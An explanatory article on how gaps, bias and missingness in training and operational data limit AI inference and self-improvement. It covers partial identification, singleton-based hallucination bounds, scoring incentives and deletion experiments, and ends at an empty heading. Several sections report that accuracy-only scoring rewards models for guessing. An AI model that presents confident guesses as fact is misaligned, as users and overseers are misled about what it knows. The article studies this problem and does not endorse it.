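# How incomplete training data and missing information affect the reasoning and self-improvement of advanced AI systems

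## What it means for an AI system's data to be incomplete

An artificial intelligence system learns from a large body of data before anyone uses it, and works from another, usually much smaller, body of data each time someone gives it a task. Either is incomplete if it lacks something relevant to the task. A common-sense view is that a system missing relevant data will learn wrongly, explain what it observes wrongly, and improve itself poorly.

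In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the economists Dominitz and Manski argue that nearly all the data people collect to guide decisions have gaps, that collecting more data in the same way does not fill them, and that nothing so far suggests present-day machine learning will handle them better than humans do. They do not claim that machines will handle the gaps badly, and they allow that an approach nobody has yet imagined might do better.

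A capable system may be able to fill a gap in its data by looking something up, running a test or writing its own practice material. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, a news article on AI systems that automate AI research, includes the judgement that synthetic data (training material that a model has written) seem to fill gaps fairly effectively where a machine can check the answers, as in mathematics. Whether a system can fill a particular gap depends a good deal on what is missing, where it is missing from, and why.

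### Where a language model gets its information

Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, take in information in stages. The first is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous collection of text. Most of that text comes from the web, with books, computer code and scientific papers added. Pretraining gives the model its general knowledge and command of language.

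Mid-training keeps the same prediction task as pretraining but changes the data. According to *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), developers add more mathematics, code, long documents and question-and-answer pairs, and keep some general text so that the model does not lose what it has already learned. For the Llama 3 models, the split was 30% new datasets and 70% the usual mix. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition, and uses it for any intermediate-sized phase between pretraining and the final stage.

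That final stage is post-training, which *Reinforcement Mid-Training* (2025) divides into supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model tries answers, and the training software adjusts it towards those that earn a reward, for instance because a program it wrote passed its tests. Reinforcement learning therefore mostly adds feedback on the model's own attempts, and rather little new text about the world.

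The data described so far are training data, which a model learns from before anyone puts it to use. Operational data are the information available to a system while it does a task, including anything it can look up. They include the question itself and any documents, records or sensor readings. They also include much of what *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) calls the harness, which is the set of standing instructions, tools, stored memories and searchable documents around a model that turns it into an agent. Using operational data does not ordinarily change the model. An exception is test-time training, in which a system updates the model's internal parameters during use, so the distinction between the two kinds of data is less clear.

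The line matters because the remedies differ. Suppose a drug came on the market after the developers had collected their text. That is a gap in the training data, and a system with a search tool can get round it by reading the label. Now suppose a doctor asks for a dose that depends on body weight and leaves out the weight. The gap is in the operational data, and no amount of pretraining will close it, since this patient's weight appears in no corpus. The system can ask, or decline to give a figure, or guess. (A plausible false statement that a model presents as fact goes by the name of hallucination, and theorists have tried to bound how often missing facts lead to it.)

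### Gap, bias and noise

A hospital ward keeps a table of its patients' temperatures. If nobody measured one patient on Tuesday night, the table has a gap. If the nurses measure only the patients who look feverish, the ward's average will be too high even if every figure is correct, which is a bias. If a nurse types 39.7 for a patient whose temperature is 37.9, the value is present but wrong, which is noise.

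These problems overlap. The ward's average is biased because nobody took readings from people who looked well. Economists found the same problem in wage data, as Dominitz and Manski recount. People take a job if it pays more than some personal minimum and otherwise stay out of work, so researchers can observe only the wages that someone accepted. Data can also be biased when nothing is missing, for example if the thermometer reads half a degree high.

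Random errors in both directions tend to cancel in an average, so noise is often considered a mild problem, but they do not cancel in every calculation. Econometricians have studied even purely random measurement error as a separate problem since the 1930s, and Dominitz and Manski list measurement error and corrupted data alongside missing data, not as types of it.

Some data are missing by accident or because people refused to provide them. In the Current Population Survey, a large household survey in the United States, more than 40% of the answers on income are missing. Other data are missing because they logically cannot exist. For example, a patient who received treatment B has no outcome under treatment A, so better record-keeping cannot supply one.

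### Three missingness mechanisms

The missingness mechanism is the process that determines which data are missing, and statisticians distinguish three types. The scheme goes back to Donald Rubin, who urged practitioners in a 1976 paper to think about the causes of missing data far more often than they did. Here *R* denotes the pattern of missing data, *Y*obs the recorded values, and *Y*mis the missing values.

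- Missing completely at random: P(*R* | *Y*obs, *Y*mis) = P(*R*). The losses have nothing to do with the data.
- Missing at random: P(*R* | *Y*obs, *Y*mis) = P(*R* | *Y*obs). The losses depend only on things the record contains.
- Missing not at random: *R* still depends on *Y*mis after one takes *Y*obs into account. The missing values help to decide that they go missing.

One example can illustrate all three kinds of missing data. Suppose a laboratory runs 100 experiments with a new method, and 40 succeed. A burst pipe then ruins half the notebook pages, regardless of what is written on them. About 20 successes and 30 failures survive, and the success rate among them is still about 40%. The loss makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. Data lost in this way are called missing completely at random.

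Now suppose the laboratory uses two machines for 50 runs each. Machine A succeeds 30 times and machine B 10 times, but B's logging software loses the results of 40 of its runs, regardless of how they went. This leaves 30 successes out of 50 from A and, typically, 2 out of 10 from B. Pooling these results gives 32 out of 60, or 53%. But the booking sheet lists which machine carried out each of the 100 runs, so an analyst can give A's 60% and B's 20% equal weight and recover the true 40%. Such data are called "missing at random", even though the losses follow a clear pattern. The analyst can correct for this pattern because it depends only on which machine was used, which the laboratory recorded.

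Finally, suppose the staff record every success but only 10 of the 60 failures, because they find the rest uninteresting.

| | Experiments run | Written down |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 40 | 40 |
| Failures | 60 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 50 |
| Success rate | 40% | 80% |

The success rate in the record is twice the method's true rate, even though every entry is accurate. Running more experiments does not correct this. If the laboratory runs 10,000 experiments and keeps the same recording habits, it records 4,000 successes and 1,000 failures, which is 80% again. In general, if the true success rate is *p*, and the staff record a share *s* of successes and a share *f* of failures, the recorded rate is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*), which does not depend on the number of experiments. In this example, *p* = 0.4, *s* = 1 and *f* = 1/6, so the recorded rate is 0.8.

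The extra data only make the wrong estimate look more certain. A standard 95% interval around the 80% runs from about 69% to 91% with 50 entries, and from about 79% to 81% with 5,000. Neither interval contains the true figure. Econometricians call this an identification problem, meaning an error in inference that does not shrink as the sample grows.

Data missing not at random are also the most harmful because the record may not show that they are missing in this way. Suppose a second laboratory's method succeeds 80 times in 100, and the burst pipe destroys half its pages. Its notebook can then show 40 successes and 10 failures, exactly like the first laboratory's, even though the true success rates are 80% and 40%. Neither a person nor a machine could tell the two cases apart from the notebooks alone.

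Missing data can reverse the conclusion of a medical study. *Missing Data*, in Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents, gives the example of a treatment whose only effect is to make sick people sicker. The sickest patients drop out of the trial, leaving the healthier ones, and a comparison that ignores the dropouts will wrongly conclude that the treatment made patients healthier.

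Correcting an incomplete record requires something from outside it, which Dominitz and Manski say can be either data of a different kind or an assumption about what is missing. The laboratory could correct its figure if a purchasing ledger showed that there had been 100 runs and it was known that the staff note every success. An assumption is easier to make but riskier. For example, imputation, which fills blanks with estimates, would fill the 50 blanks at the recorded rate of 80% and give 80 successes in 100 runs.

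Researchers disagree about how much this should worry anyone with a great deal of data. Rubin held that recording more background facts about each case makes it more plausible that the data are missing at random, because whatever caused the losses is probably among those facts. If so, systems that learn from vast and detailed data would be in a good position. Manski replies that no general result supports this, and that adding a variable can even invalidate an assumption that held without it. Roderick Little, who often worked with Rubin, concedes that the observed data usually cannot show whether the assumption is true. The example of the two notebooks supports the sceptics on that point, although a richer record, such as one that includes the booking sheet, sometimes does make it possible to recover the answer.

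The training data of language models also have missingness mechanisms, some of them deliberate. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) describes FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web text from which a classifier has removed pages that score low on educational value. This filtering may well be worthwhile, but for a model trained on the remaining pages, the discarded pages are missing not at random, because they were removed for what they contained.

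### Abduction

A system working from an incomplete record usually needs abduction to interpret it. Abduction is inference from observations to the hypothesis that best explains them, and philosophers distinguish it from deduction and induction. Deduction derives what the premises guarantee. If every sample in a tray is copper and this sample is from the tray, then it is copper. Induction generalises from observed cases. If every copper sample so far has conducted electricity, we conclude that copper conducts. Abduction would apply if we connected a sample from the tray to a circuit and the lamp stayed dark. One explanation is that the sample may not be copper.

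*Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026) describes both abduction and induction as ampliative (the conclusion goes beyond the premises) and defeasible (new information can overturn it). Deduction has neither property. Philosophers have long disagreed about where induction ends and abduction begins, and some treat one as a special case of the other.

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce gave abduction its logical form. Someone observes a surprising fact that would be a matter of course if a certain hypothesis were true, so there is reason to suspect that the hypothesis is true. The modern sense is more demanding because the hypothesis must also be better than its rivals. Douven (2025), in *Supplement to Abduction*, points out that Peirce's writings on abduction never refer to a best explanation. Salimi and colleagues combine the two ideas in a two-step definition: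 the reasoner generates candidate hypotheses, then selects among them by standards such as simplicity, consistency, fit with background knowledge and predictive power.

Missing data can cause errors at either step. If nothing in the training data suggests the right hypothesis, the system may never consider it. If the operational data lack the one fact that separates two candidates, the system may choose the wrong one. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tim and Harry have fallen out, but someone has just seen them jogging together. The best explanation is that they are friends again. That explanation would seem much weaker if we also knew that their employer had signed them both up for a race.

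Simplicity is a disputed way to choose between hypotheses when the evidence doesn't settle which is true. Dominitz and Manski accept it as a practical aid in designing algorithms, but they know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. In the laboratory notebook example, the simplest reading of the 50 entries is that the method works 80% of the time, but its simplicity doesn't make it more likely to be true.

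### Self-improvement

Self-improvement is a system's use of its own outputs, trials or research to produce a better version of itself. Chen and colleagues also count producing better outputs, and they classify self-improvement by what gets better. In the most modest forms, a model revises its own draft or an agent rewrites its instructions and tools, while the underlying model stays the same. In another form, a model produces answers, a check selects the good ones, and the model trains on those. A system may also improve the check itself. In the most ambitious form, AI systems do AI research by proposing hypotheses, running experiments and looking for new algorithms. In each case, "better" means better according to some evaluator, such as a set of tests or a second model acting as judge, so any gap in the evaluator carries over into the result.

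Training an AI system on its own good answers means deliberately discarding its failures. This may be harmless when the goal is for the system to learn to produce good answers. But the remaining data are misleading for estimating how often a method works, or for deciding which of two methods should get the next month of computing time, just as a laboratory notebook would be if it recorded only successful experiments.

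Yang and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for a process that runs without continuing human annotation or correction and repeats, with each round building on the last. A single revised draft would not count. They distinguish three sources of data: existing collections that the model sifts, environments in which it acts and receives feedback, and text it generates from its own parameters. Existing collections and environments can supply facts the model lacked, but it is much less clear whether the model's own text can.

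The most ambitious form of self-improvement is recursive self-improvement. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines it in its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy. Anthropic says this has not happened yet, and that its models are still much worse than people at choosing which goals to pursue. A system that did build its own successor this way would also choose which data the successor learns from and which to leave out.

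## What theory says can and cannot be recovered from incomplete data

The two laboratories in the previous section had identical notebooks but different success rates, so nobody could work out either rate from the notebook alone, but they could still work out a range that must contain the true rate. Manski has developed this approach, called partial identification, since about 1990. A quantity is partially identified if the observed data fit more than one value of it.

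### Bounds from partial data

Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 patients and has outcomes for 800 of them, of which 400 are positive. If none of the other 200 patients had a positive outcome, the true rate is 400 in 1,000, or 40%. If all of them did, it is 600 in 1,000, or 60%. In symbols:

P(positive) = P(positive | recorded) × P(recorded) + P(positive | missing) × P(missing) = 0.5 × 0.8 + *q* × 0.2

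Here *q* is the rate among the missing patients, which could be anything from 0 to 1. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) explains that the width of the range equals the share of missing outcomes, in this case 20 percentage points. More patients with the same share of missing outcomes would not narrow it, just as more experiments did not help the laboratory. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) states that bounds of this kind are also sharp, meaning that no valid method can get a narrower range from the same data without further information or assumptions.

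If the analyst assumes that the missing patients did as well as the recorded ones, the answer is exactly 50%, but there may be little reason to believe that assumption. Weaker assumptions are often easier to defend. If the doctors are confident that the missing patients did no better than the recorded ones, *q* is at most 0.5 and the range becomes 40% to 50%.

Knowing why particular outcomes are missing also helps. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) uses a survey of HIV in Malawi, in which some results were missing because of careless data collection or because people had moved away. The analysis assumes that those losses are unrelated to HIV status, but does not assume this about results missing for other reasons. In the hospital example, suppose a computer fault wiped 150 of the 200 missing outcomes at random. The remaining 850 patients are then a fair sample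 of the whole 1,000. Of these, 400 had positive outcomes and 50 are unknown, so the rate lies between 400/850 and 450/850, or about 47% to 53%. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends adding such assumptions one at a time and reporting how much each narrows the range, so that readers can see which ones the conclusion depends on.

A common complaint is that worst-case ranges are too wide to be useful. The statistician William Cochran tried them on survey data in 1953 and gave them up for this reason, according to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023). The ranges are even wider for the effect of a treatment, because half of the relevant outcomes are always missing. Suppose 500 patients take a drug and 300 of them recover, while another 500 go without it and 200 recover. If all 1,000 had taken the drug, between 300 and 800 would have recovered. If none had taken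 it, between 200 and 700 would have recovered. The drug's effect is therefore between −40 and +60 percentage points, which leaves open whether it helps or harms. Assigning the drug by coin toss would solve the problem, but this has to be done before the patients take it.

These limits apply to both a person and a far more capable AI system if they have only the same 800 outcomes. The AI system might be better at judging which assumptions are believable. It might also phone the missing patients, and if it reached 100 of the 200, the range would shrink to 10 points.

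The calculation requires knowing how much is missing. The laboratory with 40 successes and 10 failures in its notebook can put its success rate between 40% and 90% only if it knows that it ran 100 experiments. Developers of language models usually can't compute such a range, because nobody has a list of the facts that their training text left out.

### Estimating what a sample has missed

If a sample's items are independent random draws from one source, the sample itself can be used to estimate how much it has missed. I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited Alan Turing with the idea, so it is known as the Good–Turing estimate. It estimates the missing mass, the probability that the next draw will be something the sample does not contain. The estimate is the number of singletons (items that appear exactly once) divided by the size of the sample.

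Suppose a training set contains 1,000 mentions of birthdays. For 200 people there is a single mention, and the other 800 mentions concern 40 famous people, with 20 mentions each. The estimate is 200/1,000, so there is about a 20% chance that the next mention will concern somebody new. (Singletons are 83% of the people here, but the estimate counts mentions.)

This works because, if you remove any one mention from the pile, the remaining 999 lack that person only if the person was a singleton. So 20% of the mentions name someone who appears in none of the others, and the next mention should name someone new with about the same probability. By a standard result that *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses in its proofs, an estimate from a million mentions is within about 0.6 percentage points of the true missing mass with 99% probability.

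Kalai and Vempala (2024) argue in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that some facts appear only once even in a collection the size of the web. Developers work to delete duplicates, and the minutes of public meetings are full of unremarkable facts that nobody repeats elsewhere. In many kinds of data, a constant fraction of items also appears exactly once however large the collection grows.

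The requirement that draws be random is a more serious limitation. The estimate covers only what the same source would go on to produce. If someone keeps their birthday off the internet, it is not part of the missing mass, and counting singletons will not reveal its absence.

### From judging statements to generating them

Kalai and colleagues use a classification problem called "Is-It-Valid" to relate missing mass to how often a model makes up birthdays, since a missing mass of 20% does not by itself mean that the model will make up 20% of the birthdays it gives. The task is to label plausible statements as valid or as errors. Half of the statements are valid and drawn from the same distribution as the training data, and half are errors picked at random from all possible errors.

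Any language model can take this quiz, because it gives every statement a probability. Let |*E*| be the number of possible errors and |*V*| the number of valid statements. If the model gives a statement a probability above 1/|*E*|, that counts as labelling it valid, and otherwise as labelling it an error. Kalai and colleagues then prove that

*g* ≥ 2*c* − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

where *g* is the share of errors in what the model generates and *c* is the share of quiz items that it mislabels. The ratio |*V*|/|*E*| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements above the threshold and the probability that those statements really have.

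The proof considers both kinds of mistake in the quiz. If the model labels an error as valid, it gives that error a probability above 1/|*E*|. The error makes up only 1/(2|*E*|) of the quiz, so the model generates it at least twice as often as the quiz contains it. If the model labels valid statements as errors, it gives each of them very little probability. A calibrated model still puts about the right total probability on statements below the 1/|*E*| threshold. Valid statements can account for at most |*V*|/|*E*| of that total, so the rest must go to errors.

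### The singleton theorem

The inequality has the most force for facts that have no pattern behind them. Kalai and colleagues call these arbitrary facts and define them strictly: each question has one correct answer, picked uniformly at random and independently of the answers to all other questions. Nothing in the training data then bears on the birthday of a person whom the data never mention. One can imagine that someone draws the date out of a hat after training has finished. Whatever the model has learned, its expected error on the quiz items about such people is one half, the same as a coin toss. Doubling this, as the inequality does, gives the whole of the missing mass, which the share of singletons estimates. The result holds with a probability of at least 99%:

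*g* ≥ *s* − 2/|*E*|min − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

- *s* is the share of the *N* training examples that are singletons, not counting examples in which the response is "I don't know".
- |*E*|min is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. A birthday has 364, so this term is about half a percentage point. The 2 is there because each question has two valid responses, the right answer and "I don't know".
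- The term with *N* allows for chance, and it shrinks as the training set grows.
- δ is miscalibration, as before.

Kalai and colleagues give an example in which 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the pretraining data. They expect a model fresh from pretraining to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts, but that figure is rounded. With a billion examples and perfect calibration, the formula gives a minimum of 19%. With a million examples, the allowance for chance is nearly 12 points, and the guaranteed minimum drops below 8%.

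Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated algorithm that memorises every birthday in its training data, singletons included, and gets them all right. It errs only on people it has never seen, and its error rate is still about *s*, because the singletons are used to estimate how often such people come up. The minimum error rate therefore does not imply that models get wrong the birthdays they have seen once. Since a calibrated algorithm can achieve roughly this rate, the minimum also cannot be proved to be much higher.

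### When a model can escape the bound

The theorem depends on calibration, and Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining tends to produce it. If a model gave too much probability to everything above the threshold, scaling those probabilities down would reduce its prediction error, and training would normally make such a simple improvement. As evidence, they reprint a chart showing that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. The chart covers only an old model and a narrow kind of question. More recently, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, found that repeated training can make calibration worse, so it can't be assumed.

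A model that answers "I don't know" to everything never hallucinates. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because such a model is badly calibrated. If 90% of the training examples contain a real answer, its δ is 0.9, and the bound falls to zero or below. Kalai and colleagues mention a more useful case, a program with a fixed database of questions and answers plus a calculator, which says "I don't know" to anything else. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have only been pretrained.

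Adding more "I don't know" to the pretraining data would not be enough to teach a model to say it when the model itself has no information. A model that learns to predict such text learns how often people say "I don't know" about a given kind of question.

The theorem also assumes that the model has no information beyond its training examples. If it can search a register of births, it has operational data as well and can look up a birthday it never saw in training. Kalai and Vempala suggest that consulting a database can help even if its contents come entirely from the training data, because a model has limited capacity and may not retain all of that data. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) derives hallucination from limited memory alone, in a closed world with no unseen facts. So completing the training data would not necessarily eliminate hallucination.

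The theorem also doesn't cover facts that follow a pattern. A model that has never seen the statement that 572 is less than 120,523 can still work it out from the rules for comparing numbers. Country capitals look arbitrary, but they all appear many times in the training data, and models rarely get them wrong.

A model can make mistakes even when the question contains all the information it needs. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason step by step, spelled out the word and correctly counted one. Kalai and colleagues attribute V3's mistake mainly to the model being poorly suited to the task, and point out that language models process text in chunks of words rather than letters.

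### Why models keep guessing after pretraining

Finished models could say "I don't know" more often instead of giving wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues argue that they don't because of the way developers test them. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. On such a test, guessing an unknown birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while saying "I don't know" has no chance. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

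One proposal is to tell the model in advance how many points it will lose for a wrong answer. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0. If the model should answer only when it is more than *t* confident, the penalty should be *t*/(1 − *t*) points, which is 3 points for *t* = 0.75. A model with probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of *p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3 from answering, which is above zero only if *p* is above 0.75.

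*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later, peer-reviewed version of the paper, calls this an "open rubric". Kalai and colleagues tried it on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using the 4,326 short factual questions in SimpleQA. As a precaution against hallucination, they had each model answer every question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. Under the usual scoring, this reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who went by accuracy would reject it. When the instructions stated the penalty, the precaution improved every model's score. Without the precaution, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, so they would have done better by never answering.

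The experiment is good evidence that ordinary scoring can make a useful precaution look bad, but weaker evidence that scoring explains why hallucination persists. Nobody trained a model under the new rules, and a developer could penalise wrong answers in its own training whatever the public tests reward. Better search will not remove the incentive to guess, because some questions have no available answer. OpenAI, which employed most of the researchers, concludes in its summary of the work, *Why language models hallucinate*, that for this reason accuracy will never reach 100%.

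### Hallucination and discovery

Kalai and Vempala gave an earlier, simpler form of the singleton bound, for a model that writes without a prompt after learning from documents that each contain at most one fact and no falsehoods. They assumed that all statements absent from the training data are, on average, equally likely to be true, and showed that hallucination can arise even from perfect training data. In their example, if half of the posts about what someone had for lunch, where and why appear only once in the training data, a calibrated model should make up about half of the posts of this kind that it writes. The 2025 paper added prompts, the option of saying "I don't know", and a link to classification that extends the reasoning to errors such as miscounted letters.

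The 2024 result left open whether a model could avoid hallucination by giving up calibration. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that within the same framework it can do so only if it never makes statements outside its training data. They call the probability a model gives to such statements its innovation rate. Suppose that at most 1,000 statements are true, a million statements are absent from the training data, and the model's innovation rate is 10%. Their bound then implies that, with 95% probability, at least 9.8% of the model's output is false. Nearly all the unseen statements are false and the model has no basis for picking out the true ones, so it is likely to be wrong whether it spreads its guesses widely or concentrates on a few.

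Under the weaker of their assumptions, Kalai and Vempala's bound became useless as the training set grew, which left some hope that enough data would eliminate hallucination. Das and Srivastava's bound does not depend on the size of the training set, but it becomes very loose when they translate it back into missing mass. With 1,000 true statements, a missing mass of 20% guarantees only that the hallucination rate is at least about 0.02%.

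They also ran a small test with n-gram models, simple programs that choose each word based on the few before it, trained on 2,350 customer reviews. People and language models judged whether the output could pass for a review. The share of output that failed closely tracked the share that was new. Das and Srivastava say it is unclear whether this would hold for modern language models, and looking like a review is a poor measure of being true.

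These results depend mainly on the assumption that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. That is reasonable for birthdays but not for science, where existing knowledge makes some untested hypotheses much more plausible than others. Uzunoglu and colleagues point out that under the original assumptions no learning algorithm could discover anything. They therefore add a "frontier" of unseen statements, each with a probability of being true between two limits, α and β. They think scientists often arrive at such candidates by abduction.

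A model that makes discoveries on the frontier will also make errors there. If each candidate has an even chance of being true, the model will make one error for every discovery on average, and if the chance is one in ten, it will make nine. The share of singletons therefore limits discoveries as well as errors. If we ignore miscalibration and chance, the expected share of discoveries in a model's output lies between α(1 − ρ)*s* and β*s*, where ρ is the fraction of its new statements that fall outside the frontier. With *s* = 20%, α = 0.1, β = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5, this is between 1% and 10%. The range is wide, and the formula does not give α or β for any actual science. It does suggest that text full of facts mentioned only once, which looks like a liability in the earlier theorems, may also make discovery possible.

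Nine errors for each discovery may be acceptable if something can check the results quickly, as a proof checker does in mathematics, but that error rate is much worse if each check takes a year in a laboratory. Das and Srivastava suggest that feedback on a model's output could reduce hallucination without stopping the model from saying new things.

### How often the missing facts matter

The theorems do not establish how often real tasks depend on arbitrary facts. Kalai and Vempala's figure of one half for lunches is a supposition, and the 20% for birthdays is an illustration. To fix a bug, a programmer mostly needs the code on the screen and general rules. The standard dose of a common drug is fairly arbitrary, but it appears in thousands of documents. The name of the only technician who knows why a particular laboratory machine loses its logs may appear in one document or none.

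Even a small share of such facts can matter in long tasks. If a task depends on 50 separate facts, and each has an independent 1% chance of being arbitrary and absent from both the training data and anything the system can look up, about 40% of such tasks will require at least one of these missing facts. If the chance is 0.01%, only about 0.5% will. The mathematics doesn't determine which of these figures is closer to the truth for medicine, programming or AI research.

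## Experiments that remove material from the training data

Language models tend to answer questions about obscure subjects less accurately than questions about famous ones. This may be because the training data contain less about obscure subjects, but the questions may also be harder for other reasons. In *Can We Edit LLMs for Long-Tail Biomedical Knowledge?*, Yi, Lever and colleagues (2025) counted how many papers in PubMed, a database of biomedical research, mention both halves of a medical fact, such as "diabetes" and "insulin" for the fact that insulin treats diabetes. BioMedLM, a model trained mostly on PubMed text, was about 23% less accurate, in relative terms, on facts with fewer than ten such papers than on facts with at least a thousand. However, many of the rare facts also had several correct answers, as when one disease is associated with many others, and Yi and colleagues concluded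 that this was a major reason for the poor scores. The paper counts alone therefore don't show how much of the difference is due to rarity.

Deletion experiments test how missing material affects a model. Researchers train one model on the full data and another on the same data with some material removed, then ask both the same questions, so differences in question difficulty can't explain a difference in their results. The second model also has less data overall, which could itself affect the results, so researchers need to replace the deleted material with other data or train a further model with the same amount deleted at random. Training also starts from random parameters (the numbers inside the model that training adjusts), so two models trained on identical data can behave differently, and comparing a single run of each may mislead.

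These precautions are expensive. Allen-Zhu (2025) estimates in *Physics of Language Models* that training one model with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens costs roughly $100,000, and nearly all deletion experiments use models far smaller than today's commercial ones. But the precautions let the experimenter know what is missing from the training data and why, which users of a finished model rarely know.

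### Missing facts

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on missing facts, though the models it tested are now old. To find the documents relevant to a question, the researchers looked for ones that mention both its subject and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", these are the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The method is crude. When the researchers read a sample of 300 such documents, a third contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

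Before deleting anything, the study tested existing models. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of trivia questions that had around ten relevant documents each in its training data, and more than 55% of those that had around 10,000. On a similar set of questions, people who could see the background text were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that the rare questions were not harder in themselves.

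In one experiment, researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web text. They then grouped trivia questions by how many documents in C4 were relevant to each question (1 to 10, 10 to 100, and so on), took 100 questions from each group, deleted every document relevant to any of them, and trained the model again from scratch. This removed about 30% of the collection. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents. On questions that had only a few, both models did badly and scored about the same.

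The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse in general. Kandpal and colleagues tried to account for this by looking only at the questions whose documents they had deleted, but a generally weaker model would lose some accuracy on those questions too. They could have measured that loss by training a third model on a random 70% of the documents. Still, the drop on well-documented questions was large enough that the deletions probably explain most of it.

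Deleting rare documents changed little because the first model had hardly learned anything from them, so the result for rare questions doesn't show that such documents are unimportant. For a model of that size, it made little difference whether a fact appeared in a handful of documents or in none. The algorithm in the singleton theorem does much better than this model did because it remembers everything it has seen once.

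Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, survey explanations for why language models get rare facts wrong. Each time a fact appears in training, the parameters shift slightly towards it, so the expected effect is proportional to how often the fact appears, and later updates from more common material can overwrite it. Rare names are also often split into many tokens, which makes them harder to learn. Even if the model retains the fact, it may not produce it. Many systems discard the least likely next tokens when they generate text, and these may include the right token for a rare fact. Post-training may also train a model to hedge on obscure questions. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that the fact was missing from the training data.

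Collecting more web text would probably do little to fill these gaps, because a fact that is rare in one collection is usually rare in others. Kandpal and colleagues compared five collections that different groups had put together in different ways, and ranked trivia questions by how many relevant documents each collection had. The rankings were very similar, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97, presumably because all five collections depend on what people choose to write about.

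Larger models did better on rare facts, but accuracy rose slowly with size. Kandpal and colleagues plotted BLOOM's accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents against the logarithm of its size, and the points fell close to a straight line. They extended the line and estimated that BLOOM would need more than 10^18 parameters to match people or a strong specialised system. (Their introduction mentions a quadrillion, or 10^15.) The largest BLOOM model they tested was about 300 times the size of the smallest, and a model with 10^18 parameters would be nearly six million times larger still.

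Newer models have done better than that estimate might suggest. In the results Google published with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, the model correctly answered 72% of the 1,000 short factual questions in SimpleQA Verified without searching for the answers, compared with 35% for GPT-5.1 and 29% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nobody has sorted these questions by the number of relevant documents in each model's training data, so the scores can't be placed on the earlier line. But no company has a model anywhere near 10^18 parameters, and the differences between models of broadly similar ability suggest that knowledge of obscure facts depends on choices about data and training as well as on size.

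A model may also fail on a rare subject even when the prompt contains the relevant observations. Badhe and colleagues cite a study in which open models missed about 60% of rare diseases, although the prompt described the patients' signs and symptoms. The operational data were adequate in those cases, but a model that knows little about a disease can make little use of a list of symptoms.

### A missing subject

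In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed the subject of hazardous biology from pretraining data. They wanted to know whether a developer could release a model that anyone may modify without giving users that knowledge. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on the full data and others on filtered data with up to about 9% of the documents removed. They trained the filtered models twice on some of the remaining text, so that every model was trained on the same number of tokens.

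The models trained on filtered data knew much less about the removed subject, and on one kind of test they did no better than chance. Further training on text about the subject restored the knowledge only slowly. Outside biology, the models showed no apparent loss of general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension. A gap like this doesn't show up in an average over many subjects.

Even a test on the removed subject can fail to reveal what a model doesn't know, because the model may be able to pick the right answer without that knowledge. On the standard four-option test that O'Brien and colleagues started from, always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model judges each answer separately.

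The filtered models did well when the prompt included a passage with the answer. This is good evidence that a model can look up a fact in a field it wasn't trained on. It is weaker evidence that the model can work in that field, because O'Brien and colleagues designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert who has the passage. A person who knows no chemistry can find a boiling point in a textbook, but would struggle to plan a synthesis from the same book.

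### Missing links between known facts

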